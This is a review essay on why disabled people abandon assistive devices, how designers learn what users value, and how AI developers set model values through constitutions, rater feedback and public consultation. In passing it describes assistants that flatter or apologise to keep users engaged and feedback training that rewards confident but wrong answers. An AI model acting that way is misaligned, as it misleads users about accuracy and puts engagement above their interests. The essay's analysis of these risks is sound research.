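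People can also replace one assistant with another in minutes. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a study of card payments by 174 million American consumers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year. Many of those who left probably hadn't given up AI, though the losses look worse than the abandonment of prosthetic arms. Switching rose sharply when companies released major models, and customers were much less loyal to any one company than to AI itself. Card payments also can't show who went on using a free version.

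Hirschman argued that if dissatisfied customers move back and forth between equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, and none learns that people are unhappy. Similarly, a fault shared by all the main AI assistants might hardly affect any company's subscriber numbers.

Assistants also serve many purposes. Pew Research Center found that about four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information and 38% of employed adults use them for work, while smaller shares use them for fun, medical advice or news. A woman could stop asking a chatbot about her medicines after a frightening mistake but still use it every day for email. Her account would still look active, even though she had abandoned the use that mattered most to her health.

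Recent studies of why people stop using AI give different reasons from those for abandoning prosthetic arms. *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026) reports that concerns about data, opaque algorithms and unreliable answers made teachers anxious, and that anxious teachers were more inclined to stop. Satisfaction with the tools made teachers less inclined to stop. The study measured only intentions, so some teachers who intended to stop may have kept using the tools.

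*Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026) points out that students who use AI to practise English in their own time can stop "quietly", because no teacher or course requires them to continue. Their stopping is even harder to notice than a missed appointment at a prosthetics clinic.

People sometimes keep using a tool after it makes errors. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed chat logs donated by undergraduates. The best predictor of continued use was whether ChatGPT tried to repair the conversation after an error, and an apology mattered more than a correct first answer. The Asta users who hit an error rarely came back, perhaps because a failed search gives a new user little reason to try again, whereas a student can tell ChatGPT that it has misunderstood her.

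This finding should worry anyone who treats continued use as a sign of success. A developer who trained an assistant to keep students coming back might teach it to apologise charmingly or flatter them instead of getting the answer right. Unlike a prosthetic hand, an AI assistant could use praise to win over a user it had disappointed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI, so a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has changed what they want.

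Some people keep using AI when they would rather stop. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who regretted the time they had spent on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and asked strangers how to quit. Others left because they found it too censored. Usage data alone would not show whether a teenager left out of regret or because of the censorship. People who post about quitting are unlikely to be typical users, so the posts don't show how common either reason is.

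An experiment offers stronger evidence that how much people use a tool can differ from how much it benefits them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most used AI mainly for productivity, not company. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising, partly because they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI.

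Loneliness is only one part of well-being, and some participants may have reasonably decided that AI's help with their work was worth being a little lonelier. Asking people for help may also be less welcome to someone who already has to do it all day.

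## Which methods find out what disabled users value?

Usage logs show what people do with a device, but a designer who wants to know why usually has to ask them. People may answer differently before they choose a device, while they use it, and after they give it up. Home trials can reveal wishes that people didn't know they had. Researchers have done little to test whether any of these methods reduces abandonment.

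### Matching a person with a device

Scherer's Matching Person and Technology model, which explains abandonment as a mismatch, is also a procedure for choosing a device. The user works through a questionnaire with a professional, often an occupational therapist. *Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment* describes a 66-item version that takes 25 minutes to an hour. The user rates abilities such as hearing and grip, then picks the parts of life she most wants to improve, such as self-care or the freedom to go where she likes. Other questions cover her mood, her goals and the support she gets. The last 12 items cover a particular device, including whether it fits her habits and whether she would feel self-conscious using it among friends.

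The resulting profile can expose a problem before anyone orders the device. A man might say that going out matters most to him but he would be embarrassed to use a walker in front of friends. His therapist could then discuss other devices with him. But he is predicting how he would feel about something he may never have used. Young, too, might have rated her bionic hand very highly in 2018.

There is only weak evidence that the questionnaire can identify people at risk of abandoning a device. Researchers in Spain gave it to 80 people with mobility aids, 14 of whom had stopped or interrupted their use. Those 14 did not differ significantly from the others on any item. In a separate analysis, three items correlated with stopping, including frequent frustration and anger, but about three of the 66 items would be expected to do so by chance alone. With only 14 people who had stopped or interrupted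 use, the researchers could also have missed real differences. The questionnaire may still be useful for prompting therapists to ask about things they would otherwise overlook.

### Scoring satisfaction and impact

Two common questionnaires are about a device the person already uses. In QUEST, the Quebec User Evaluation of Satisfaction with Assistive Technology, the user rates 12 items from 1 to 5. Eight cover the device, such as its weight and comfort, and four cover services such as repairs. The user then picks the three items that matter most to her. In PIADS, which Kim and colleagues used with their robot arm, the user rates 26 aspects of her life, and the ratings are averaged into scores for competence, adaptability and self-esteem.

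QUEST and PIADS can give different impressions of the same device. Suppose a man's hearing aid works well but embarrasses him. He could give it the highest score on QUEST, which has no item about appearance. PIADS would record the embarrassment, but not whether it came from the hearing aid's colour or a colleague's joke.

Scores like these let researchers compare devices or follow one person over time. *Assessment and counseling to get the best efficiency and effectiveness* (Pousada García, Groba Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan to measure the psychosocial impact of devices based on robotics and AI. But a scale covers only the topics its developers chose.

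The wording of a question can also keep people from saying what they care about. In the focus groups described in *Consumer perspectives on assistive technology outcomes* (2013), people talked about long periods of frustration and uneven service only after the researchers removed the word "outcomes" from their questions. The researchers recommend avoiding professional jargon in surveys.

### Co-design workshops

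In a co-design workshop, a small group of users works with designers on a problem, often using photographs, models or drawing materials. The designers collect sketches, complaints and ideas, and participants can raise problems that aren't on any questionnaire. However, participants may say little if the materials don't suit them or other people dominate the discussion.

*Participatory Design for Assistive Mobility in Indian Homes, Grounded in Lived Experience* (Rautela, Swain and Vasudevan, 2026) studied how 22 people with impaired legs moved around their homes. The researchers interviewed six people at a government health centre near Delhi, then held workshops with two of them and 16 others. Workshop participants each received a booklet in Hindi and English with photographs of kitchens, bathrooms and steps, pictures of existing devices, and drawings of imaginary future ones. They could respond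 by writing, drawing or adding stickers.

At the larger workshop, 10 of the 16 participants responded actively to the pages about the layout of a home, for example by marking the height they wanted for a kitchen counter. Four responded to the pages about existing devices, and two to those about future devices. The comments on future devices were mostly doubts about cost, space and whether the devices would work.

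When Rautela and colleagues asked about improvements, the conversation often moved from devices to government subsidies and services, and they treat this shift as a finding. Both women interviewed wanted to manage daily activities on their own, especially using the bathroom, while most of the men talked about policy and about subsidised devices that were too bulky to use at home. Someone who can get only a subsidised wheelchair that doesn't fit through her bathroom door gains little from helping to design a better one she can't afford.

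The interviews took place during a disability camp at a government hospital, which may have led people to think about public services and encouraged such answers. The study was also a pilot without formal institutional ethics approval, although participants gave written consent.

Some of what people wanted did not depend on a device. One woman wished she could bake, but she rarely entered the kitchen because her family thought it was too demanding for her. A narrower wheelchair might get her through the door, but her family would still have to change their minds.

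### Eating with the robot outside the laboratory

In a home trial, people use a working device at home while researchers observe, keep records and interview them. Researchers at the University of Washington ran one with a robot arm that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe how they developed the system with two community researchers, disabled people who joined the project as partners and co-authors.

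The first was Tyler Schrenk, who had paralysis in all four limbs after a spinal cord injury. For a long time he let only his mother feed him, and he wondered why he would rather go without food than let someone else do it. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge."

Schrenk and the engineers listed what could go wrong during a meal. The user might cough or get drawn into a conversation, the food might fall off the fork, or the robot might stop too far from the user's face. Schrenk pointed out users could handle many of these problems themselves if they could repeat a movement, steer the arm or adapt it to their surroundings. The group therefore made customisation and user control two of its five design principles, alongside portability, safety and reliability.

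The group planned to hold its first multi-day trial in Schrenk's home, but he died in 2023, a few months before it was due to start. His friend Jonathan Ko, who also has quadriplegia, continued the work in his honour.

To eat with the robot, the user taps a piece of food on a live camera image in a web app. Software outlines the food it identifies from the tap, and the user confirms the selection or tries again. The arm spears the food and waits. When the user is ready, the robot detects their face and brings the fork to their mouth. The user can pause the arm at any time and steer it directly, or set some steps to continue automatically.

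Ko and five people with motor impairments each ate a meal of their choice with the robot in an office, conference room or cafeteria. The researchers left out customisation and direct steering for these meals. Afterwards, the participants filled in a standard usability questionnaire, on which C is an average grade.

| Participant | Feeds self without the robot | Typical time per bite | Attempts that picked up food | Usability grade |
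|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 2 min 26 s | 79% | D |
| 2 | Never | 1 min 10 s | 65% | C |
| 3 | Sometimes | 1 min 0 s | 69% | F |
| 4 | Never | 1 min 10 s | 88% | A+ |
| 5 | Sometimes | 1 min 15 s | 79% | B+ |
| Ko | Never | 1 min 41 s | 78% | A |

Speed was a poor guide to what people thought of the robot. Participant 3 had the quickest bites but gave the lowest grade. He already had a way of feeding himself that did much of what the robot did, though he thought the robot would help people without one. Ko took much longer per bite and gave the robot an A. The robot was slow for everyone, since people without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite.

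Participants generally felt more independent and more in control with the robot than when a caregiver fed them. But researchers had to step in at least once during every meal, for example to move the plate or restart software.

### Five days at home

Ko then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. Beforehand, he chose five goals with the researchers and an occupational therapist. He wanted to eat dinner in front of the television, eat alongside a caregiver, feed himself while a caregiver did other work, and have both breakfast and a snack while working.

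He fed himself at all ten meals. The therapist judged that he had gone from depending on others to needing only supervision, meaning that a caregiver stands by and occasionally helps. Nanavati and colleagues draw three lessons from the trial.

The researchers concluded that customisation lets users adapt a robot to the many physical arrangements of a home. Ko spent some days in bed and others in his wheelchair, with a laptop and a mouth-operated joystick in the robot's way. He began each meal by checking the arm's positions and changing them if necessary. Once, when reflections on his forehead interfered with the face detection, he had a caregiver put a cap on him. But when the researchers discussed letting him customise the robot's model of its surroundings, he told them to "totally automate that".

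Their second lesson is that things will go wrong, and that variable autonomy, which lets users take over as much of the work as necessary, helps them recover. The robot picked up at least 80% of bites on its own in only five of the ten meals. When its face detection was unreliable, Ko didn't want it approaching his eyes, so he steered the fork himself. This took many commands until he found a starting position from which he could bring the fork to his mouth by pressing one button to turn a single joint. The engineers had not anticipated this use of the settings.

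The third lesson is that a robot's benefits depend on context. Ko enjoyed using it at dinner, but breakfast felt rushed. He achieved his first three goals but could not work while eating, because he types by dictation, which he can't do while chewing, and he couldn't read while watching the robot. By the end he had changed his mind about the goal, deciding that food was "worth your attention". A questionnaire before the trial would have recorded working through breakfast as something he wanted, and the engineers might have tried to make it possible.

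Caregivers also affected when it was worth using the robot. One caregiver said they had to feed Ko themselves when he was in a hurry, because setting up the robot took too long. Ko thought that would be a reasonable choice.

Ko had helped develop the robot, so he knew it better than a new customer and may have been more forgiving. The researchers set it up, cut the food and stayed for the meals. Ko thought that without people waiting for him, he could have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and taken another. Five days was also too short to tell whether he would still be using the robot after a year. The robot costs about $50,000, far more than most people could pay.

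### Longer trials and adjustable settings

Users can also compare devices in home trials. *Case Study*, on satisfaction with computer controls, describes ten-day trials of three hands-free devices. Someone who has used all three at home can say what she would give up by choosing one, which is hard to judge from a demonstration.

In a trial of an eye-operated home control system, researchers didn't tell participants that the system recorded each use. *Usability, occupational performance and satisfaction evaluation of a smart environment* explains that participants therefore used it because they needed or wanted to, not because they felt obliged. But secretly recording what people do at home invades their privacy. Researchers could instead tell participants about the log and promise that low use won't affect their care or funding.

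In any trial, researchers can gather evidence of what a user values by letting her adjust the device's speed, position or level of automation and recording what she chooses and when. Unlike a questionnaire answer, each choice has an effect she notices immediately, and she can change it if she dislikes the result.

The settings still don't show why people chose them. A man who slows down a feeding robot may be afraid of the fork or may need more time to chew. He may also leave a poor setting alone because changing it is too much trouble, as some people may have done with the autonomy dial. Researchers therefore need to ask people about their choices as well as record them. Recorded settings also can't show whether people would have preferred an option the researchers left out. No matter how Ko adjusted the robot, it approached his mouth at eye level, and he would have preferred it to come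 from below.

### Asking people who have stopped

Researchers can use exit interviews to find out why someone no longer uses a device. The interviewer should start from a list of everyone who received the device, not just the clinic's current patients. She can ask when the person last used it, what happened that day, how he manages now, and what would make him try it again.

Interviewers need to reach people soon after they abandon a device, before they forget the details. They should also ask similar questions of people who kept the same device, because in the Austrian survey many people who still wore a prosthetic arm had the same complaints as those who had stopped.

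Researchers sometimes check whether people still use a device without asking why or why not. The Spanish team contacted its participants again after six months, but only to find out whether they were still using their mobility aids. This gave the team a rate of non-use but no new explanation for it.

Other studies ask people who know the users rather than the users themselves. In *A Retrospective Study of the Use and Abandonment of Assistive Devices*, Hoffman and Ault followed up 15 devices that engineering students had built for particular disabled children and young adults. They got most of their information from staff at the residential facility where nearly all the users had lived. The study reports that the user of one device, a cart for moving dishes, lost interest in the task. Interviewing him might have revealed whether he had ever wanted to move dishes.

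### When disabled people lead

Any of these methods can leave the important decisions to people who aren't disabled. For example, a company can run an excellent workshop about a product that the participants would never have chosen to build. The table shows how power typically differs between three ways of working.

| | Consultation | Participatory design | Disability-led design |
|---|---|---|---|
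| Who defines the problem | The company or university | Designers and users together | Disabled people |
| Who controls the budget | The company or university | Usually the company or university | Disabled people or their organisation |
| Who can stop the project | The company or university | Usually the company or university, though users can leave | Disabled people |

The feeding robot is a strong example of participatory design. Schrenk helped set its principles, and Nanavati and colleagues say that this kind of research requires sharing power and resources. But the money came from the university, corporate gifts, and American science, health and defence agencies. The researchers don't report that Schrenk or Ko controlled the budget or could have ended the project.

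Control of the budget matters because people could spend it on something else. $50,000 would pay for 2,000 hours of a caregiver's time at an illustrative $25 an hour. Some people who need help eating might prefer that, or a wider kitchen door, to a robot. Schrenk might still have chosen the robot, since he disliked having other people feed him. Researchers with a grant to build robots can ask how the robot should work, but they may not be allowed to spend the money on caregivers.

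The power to stop a project matters for a similar reason. If a blind adviser tells a company that its vibrating shoes solve no real problem, the company can ignore her advice. If an organisation of blind people were paying for the shoes, it could cancel the project and campaign for safer road crossings instead.

Disabled leaders can also be wrong about what other disabled people want. A blind engineer who loves gadgets may not want the same things as someone who lost her sight at 75. A disability-led project still needs trials with a range of users.

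### Devices that users make themselves

When people build their own devices, they also decide what would count as solving their problem. In *Not Seeing the Whole Picture*, Kosa, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave nine blind and low-vision people a kit of sensors and outputs, such as a camera, a light sensor and a vibrating module. A voice-based AI assistant on a phone helped them choose and program the parts. They worked on 14 devices in sessions of about two and a half hours.

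Some of their ideas were very specific. One woman with low vision sometimes forgot to blow out her candles, so she made an alert with a light sensor. A blind man designed a tool belt that would sound when he came within two metres of a large object. Either device might have too few buyers for a manufacturer to make it.

The AI assistant made the kit easier to use. One participant liked being able to ask it questions without taking up anyone's time. But it offered features the kit didn't have. When a woman wanted help finding a bus stop, which the camera could not recognise, the assistant suggested detecting any kind of sign. It also couldn't tell when someone was holding a sensor the wrong way round.

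Errors like these can mislead researchers who look only at the finished device. The woman who wanted to find her bus stop accepted the assistant's first suggestion and ended up with a detector for signs in general. Researchers might conclude from the device that she wanted to know about signs. The assistant used GPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed, and an assistant that could see the parts might have caught some of these mistakes. Researchers would still need to ask users whether the finished device was what they had wanted.

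The researchers, not the participants, led the study. They built the kit and chose its parts, and some participants needed help thinking of a problem to work on. Several thought they would have better ideas if they could take the kit home. Making a device, such as the candle alarm, also shifts work to the user, who may then have to repair it herself.

### Does involvement reduce abandonment?

Phillips and Zhao found that people more often gave up devices if nobody had considered their opinion. This is the best-known evidence that involving users reduces abandonment, but it is a correlation. Clinics that ask for people's opinions may also fit devices better or repair them faster.

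A later survey in Bangladesh, *User involvement in service delivery predicts outcomes of assistive technology use* (Borg, Larsson and colleagues, 2012), found a similar pattern for some benefits. It drew on interviews with 136 people with hearing aids and 149 with wheelchairs. Wheelchair users whom staff had asked about their needs or plans had about three times the odds of reporting few remaining difficulties moving around, before adjustment for other factors. They also more often reported a much better quality of life, but they did not use their wheelchairs for more hours a day.

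Training had an even stronger link with satisfaction among wheelchair users; those who received it had about five times the odds of giving a top rating. Everyone in the analysis still used their device, so the survey can't show whether asking or training people prevented abandonment.

Randomised trials could separate the effect of involvement from other differences between clinics, but they seem to be rare. Mortenson, Demers and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of a caregiver-inclusive assistive technology intervention*, assigned 90 pairs of older Canadians and family caregivers to one of two services and followed them for 58 weeks. In one service, a therapist worked with both members of the pair to choose which problems to tackle and agree on a plan. The other was the usual service.

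Use of the devices provided was 92.4% in the collaborative group and 72.1% in the other group, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.153). The groups also did not differ significantly in the older people's independence or the burden on their caregivers.

The trial was a weak test of involvement because therapists in the usual service often involved caregivers too. It also tested caregivers' involvement more than device users' involvement. The collaborative group received more visits and more devices, so even a clear difference between the groups would not have shown that involvement caused it. A trial would need about 290 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in abandonment from 30% to 20%.

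Hoffman and Ault's follow-up suggests that designing a device for one person isn't enough to keep it in use. Three of the 15 custom devices were still in use in 1995, and four others had been used for more than a year before the user's needs changed. Three early devices lasted six months or less, which Hoffman and Ault attribute partly to not keeping users and staff involved during the design. Several later devices failed because the students ran out of time for testing, or because nobody was available to repair them after the students graduated.

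Involvement might also lower the abandonment rate without increasing the number of people who keep using a device. Suppose a clinic gives 100 people a device that 30 of them don't want, and those 30 stop using it. If the clinic had asked first, 20 of the 30 might have declined. It would then have supplied 80 devices, and 10 people would have abandoned theirs, a rate of 12.5% instead of 30%. The same 70 people would be using the device either way, though asking would have saved the clinic money and spared 20 people a device they didn't want.

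Barak Ventura and colleagues call the basic research on abandonment limited and outdated, and ask for studies that test specific explanations. For now, the case for involving users rests partly on correlations and partly on fairness, since users have to live with the device.

### How participation goes wrong

Consultation is a token gesture if users can't change the design, and one way to check is to look for a decision that the designers reversed. In Rainbolt, Sathanur and colleagues' *Study in Spoons*, the Washington group adapted its feeding robot to use a spoon. The researchers considered having the robot wipe the spoon on the bowl to prevent drips, and worried that an unusual spoon might make meals socially awkward. A community researcher with quadriplegia told them that wiping would waste time and that he cared much more about how well the spoon worked than how it looked. They dropped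 the wiping and began designing a longer spoon.

He also suggested a type of plate many disabled people already use, with one high side that the robot could push food against. But he had only watched videos, which didn't show the delays when the robot failed to plan a path. He might have had different priorities after using the robot to eat a whole bowl of soup.

Participation is also work, and researchers don't always pay for it. Borg and colleagues offered their participants no incentives. People with spare time and energy can join unpaid projects most easily, so designers may hear least from those who are exhausted or short of money. Payment can also cause problems if it reduces participants' disability benefits.

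Some designers try to understand a disability by simulating it. A sighted person who puts on a blindfold experiences sudden blindness without the skills that blind people develop over years. She may conclude that walking down a corridor is terrifying and that blind people need an elaborate navigation device. Testing with non-disabled people carries a similar risk. When Rainbolt and colleagues filmed themselves eating pecans with a feeding robot, it kept scooping from the same spot until it had dug a pit. They shook the bowl to level the nuts, which the robot's intended users could not do. They recognised this, but testers could easily overlook it in a quick test.

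Caregivers and professionals often speak for users, sometimes because there is no easy alternative. In the Bangladesh survey, when interviewers couldn't communicate with a participant, they relied on someone else, most often the participant's mother. A mother might know how many hours a day her son wore his hearing aid, but not how much it improved his enjoyment of life. Researchers can reduce this problem by providing sign language interpreters or communication aids, and by analysing answers from relatives separately.

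People who can't answer questions may still be able to show what they prefer. In *Perspectives on access and usage of assistive technology*, a South African occupational therapist says that some patients with intellectual disabilities weren't interested in an adapted spoon because it looked different and was "painted in a funny way". The patients may also have disliked its shape or weight. Staff could put a plain version beside the painted one at several meals and see which the patients pick up.

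## Can these methods set the values of general AI systems?

A therapist can give one patient a plain spoon and another a painted one, but a company that trains a general AI model starts all its users with the same model. A change that suits most users can therefore make the model worse for a few. Methods from device design can help the company find out what disabled people want. They offer less guidance on how much weight to give a small group's wishes when most users want something else, because a designer fitting a device to one person rarely faces that choice.

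### How general models get their values

Developers shape a model's behaviour with written principles, human ratings and feedback from users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. In this approach, called Constitutional AI, a model typically compares possible answers against the principles, and developers train it towards those that fit better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the unexplained choices of paid raters.

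OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it contains a small set of hard rules that users can't override and a larger set of defaults that they can. The model may adapt its tone to the conversation without being told to, but it should depart from defaults such as truthfulness only if the user explicitly asks.

Ratings cover much that the principles leave open, but raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (2025) warns that training on immediate positive feedback can therefore reward inaccurate answers. A blind man might highly rate a clear, confident reading of his medicine label and learn only later that the dose was wrong.

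### How averaging can override a minority

Suppose a developer is considering removing the warnings that an image-description tool gives when it is unsure. Raters score the change on a scale from −10 to +10. The 98% who can see the picture find the warnings slightly tedious and score their removal at +1. The 2% who are blind rely on the warnings and score it at −10. The mean score is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = +0.78, so a developer who goes by the mean removes the warnings.

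The warnings would stay only if blind people made up more than 9% of the raters, or if they scored removing the warnings below −49, which the scale doesn't allow. On this scale, a wrong dose counts as only ten times worse than a tedious sentence.

Comparisons between two answers can hide even more, because they don't record how much each rater cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard training on comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to each alternative. With only two options, this amounts to a majority vote. Removing the warnings would win 98% of comparisons even if blind raters cared a thousand times as much as everyone else.

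Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves it for most students but could leave poorer students without the information they need to afford college.

Comparisons do reveal something about how much people care if those who hardly care choose inconsistently. Some sighted raters might pick the version with warnings almost at random, which would narrow the majority. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a formula for how much a developer can still lose in the worst case, even with unlimited raters who each make one comparison:

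worst-case ratio = (β ÷ 2) × (e^β + 1) ÷ (e^β − 1)

The ratio divides the benefit users could get from the best single policy by the benefit they get from the one the developer learns. β measures how reliably people pick the option that is better for them. The ratio is 1.08 at β = 1 and about 5 at β = 10, where users might get a fifth of the available benefit. More reliable raters make the worst case worse because their choices look the same whether they care a little or a lot.

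One proposed remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested it on film reviews, with a majority who liked positive reviews and a minority who liked concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the population before the method served it nearly as well as the majority. When the minority was smaller, the software had too few ratings to learn its preferences, so the method might do little for a group that makes up 2% of the population.

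Mukherjee and colleagues instead use everyone's ratings to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's ratings to learn how it differs. A company could also recruit enough blind raters to make their share of the rater pool much larger than their share of the population. It would then know what they want, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give those preferences.

Averaging can also produce a model that suits hardly anyone. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters. A third preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. Software trained on all the ratings predicted 46.9% of choices, slightly worse than random guessing, while separate software for each cluster of preferences predicted 67.9%. Because the groups were the same size and the raters weren't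 real, this is weak evidence about how real minorities fare.

### Asking the public

Several projects in 2023 and 2024 tried to gather values from people beyond a company's staff and raters. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues trained one model on principles collected from a representative sample of American adults and another on Anthropic's own principles. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks, such as mathematics.

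A representative sample still contains few people from any small group. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process offers no formal guarantees, and suggests treating the choice of principles as an election with many winners. Under a proportional voting rule, a like-minded group making up 2% of voters could secure one principle out of 50. If the organisers took the 50 most popular principles instead, that group might get none. But even a proportional rule couldn't guarantee the group a place in a constitution of ten principles.

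In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about language models' answers. They present the discussions as a way to find out what norms each group wants, a step that comes before training a model on those norms.

Klingefjord and colleagues developed the moral graph to find values that people endorse on reflection. In its first trial, which OpenAI funded, 500 people chosen to represent the US population considered divisive cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who wants advice about abortion. *OpenAI x DFT* describes the result as a map of the population's "wisest" moral intuitions that developers could use to align a model. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links people's ratings of chatbot answers to information about who they are, so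 researchers can check whether groups' ratings differ before averaging them.

OpenAI later used public input to revise its rules, the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each one. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidance on political content, but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or to allow political content tailored to particular audiences. The researchers did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

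Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) analysed these participants' reasons in *CoVal*. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10 and could add their own. One version of the dataset keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt. The researchers acknowledge that this shorter version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives".

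The two versions predicted the crowd's average ranking about equally well, ordering 75% and 76% of pairs correctly. The shorter version may still lose something important, such as minority views, which an average ranking also dilutes.

The full version uses a scoring rule that can favour one person over many. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people rate "leave out warnings" at +1, its weight is 1 × 2 = 2. If one blind participant writes "say when the picture is blurred" and rates it at +10, its weight is 10 × 1 = 10, so an answer with the warning scores higher. The rule would give as much weight to one person's eccentric demand. Hitzig and colleagues offer the scores for diagnosing a model's behaviour, not as a training target.

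A blind participant also has to receive the prompt. On average, about 17 people rated each prompt. If 2% of participants were blind and researchers assigned prompts at random, 71% of the prompts would have no blind rater.

Anthropic reported on the Collective Constitutional AI experiment in 2023. Its more recent *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these discussions might inform Claude's constitution. It plans to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next, but does not list disability organisations among its past or planned participants.

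### How disabled people judge chatbots' answers

In 2023, Gadiraju and colleagues held focus groups in which disabled people judged language models' answers. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), participants found the answers subtly offensive and reductive. The focus group paper's title begins with the quotation "I wouldn't say offensive but...", which suggests why a filter for abusive language would miss the problem.

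In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) of Microsoft turned such judgements into a test. They held workshops with more than 100 disabled people, then worked with disabled contributors to define 12 categories of harm. The contributors could remove any category they didn't recognise as a real harm, but they couldn't insist on including one, because each category also had to appear in models' answers.

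The team wrote 175 prompts and put each to three models. Two members of a four-person group with experience of disability judged each of the 525 answers. They disagreed about 143 (27%), and a fifth person settled those cases. Overall, 23.6% of the answers counted as harmful. Even ordinary questions produced harmful answers about one time in seven. One answer told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Another gave someone who was afraid to leave the house a full list of what could go wrong outside.

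Kim and colleagues tested Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, which newer models have since overtaken, so these rates are weak evidence about today's assistants. The comparison with automated checks may stay relevant for longer. Two standard classifiers flagged only 1% and 2% of the answers that the human judges considered harmful. They were built to detect abuse and hate speech, so they can miss harm in ordinary answers such as instructions for frying an egg.

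Language models can also miss contempt for disabled people. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) found that four models recognised language about autism but often missed its harmful connotations. The models tended to match keywords, while human judges considered the context and who was speaking.

But disabled people don't always prefer human judgements. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled participants read notes on ableist language, some written by GPT-4o and some by trained members of the disability community. They agreed with both equally but preferred the AI's, which they found more consistent and easier to read, though they valued the emotional depth of the human notes. AI could therefore help reviewers find offensive wording, but a reviewer has to know how blind people cook to notice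 that an answer would make a blind cook burn his fingers.

### Consultation without power

Companies can consult people without letting them decide anything. Mona Sloane and colleagues call participation used for show "participation-washing". Fernando Delgado, Abeba Birhane and their respective co-authors distinguish being consulted from having power over a system. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, similarly objects that Claude's constitution leaves the decisions to Anthropic, and that its thoroughness makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. A Lawfare article raises the question of whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

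OpenAI can reply that its survey changed some rules, so it was more than a token consultation. It says it keeps the final decision because participants ranked answers to specific prompts and may not have considered whether a permissive rule could allow mass political manipulation. This is a fair reason to review their proposals, but a company could also use such a review to reject changes merely because they are expensive. If it published its reasons for each refusal, outsiders could at least tell whether it rejected a change because of the risk or the cost.

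Even the disabled contributors to DisaBench had limited power. They could veto a category of harm, but not the release of a model. The person who settled the 143 disputes was an expert in finding models' failures and had no experience of disability. Kim and colleagues report that this person noticed fewer subtle harms than judges who had the disability the question was about. A company could easily fix this by having several disabled people settle disputes.

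Disabled people might still disagree with one another. Pairs of judges agreed on whether an answer was pitying barely more often than they would by chance. Judges also tended to find prompts more harmful when the prompts concerned their own disability. Acceptable terms also differ between languages, as "handicapped" is an official term in French but offensive in English. A company would never act if it waited until all disabled people agreed, but if it consulted only one adviser, it would get only that person's opinion.

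*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreements stay on record. A rule against telling blind people to touch hot pans would be settled, while a rule about whether to call someone "disabled" or "a person with a disability" would be contested. In the contested case, a model could follow the user's own wording.

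Companies might also object to the cost. In DisaBench, two people judged each of 525 answers, or 1,050 judgements in total. At an assumed five minutes per judgement and $50 an hour, that would cost about $4,400. Repeating this in ten languages for 12 model releases a year would cost about $525,000, which a leading AI company could afford but a small charity could not. Finding enough people may be harder, since the same few Deaf or blind experts could end up judging every release.

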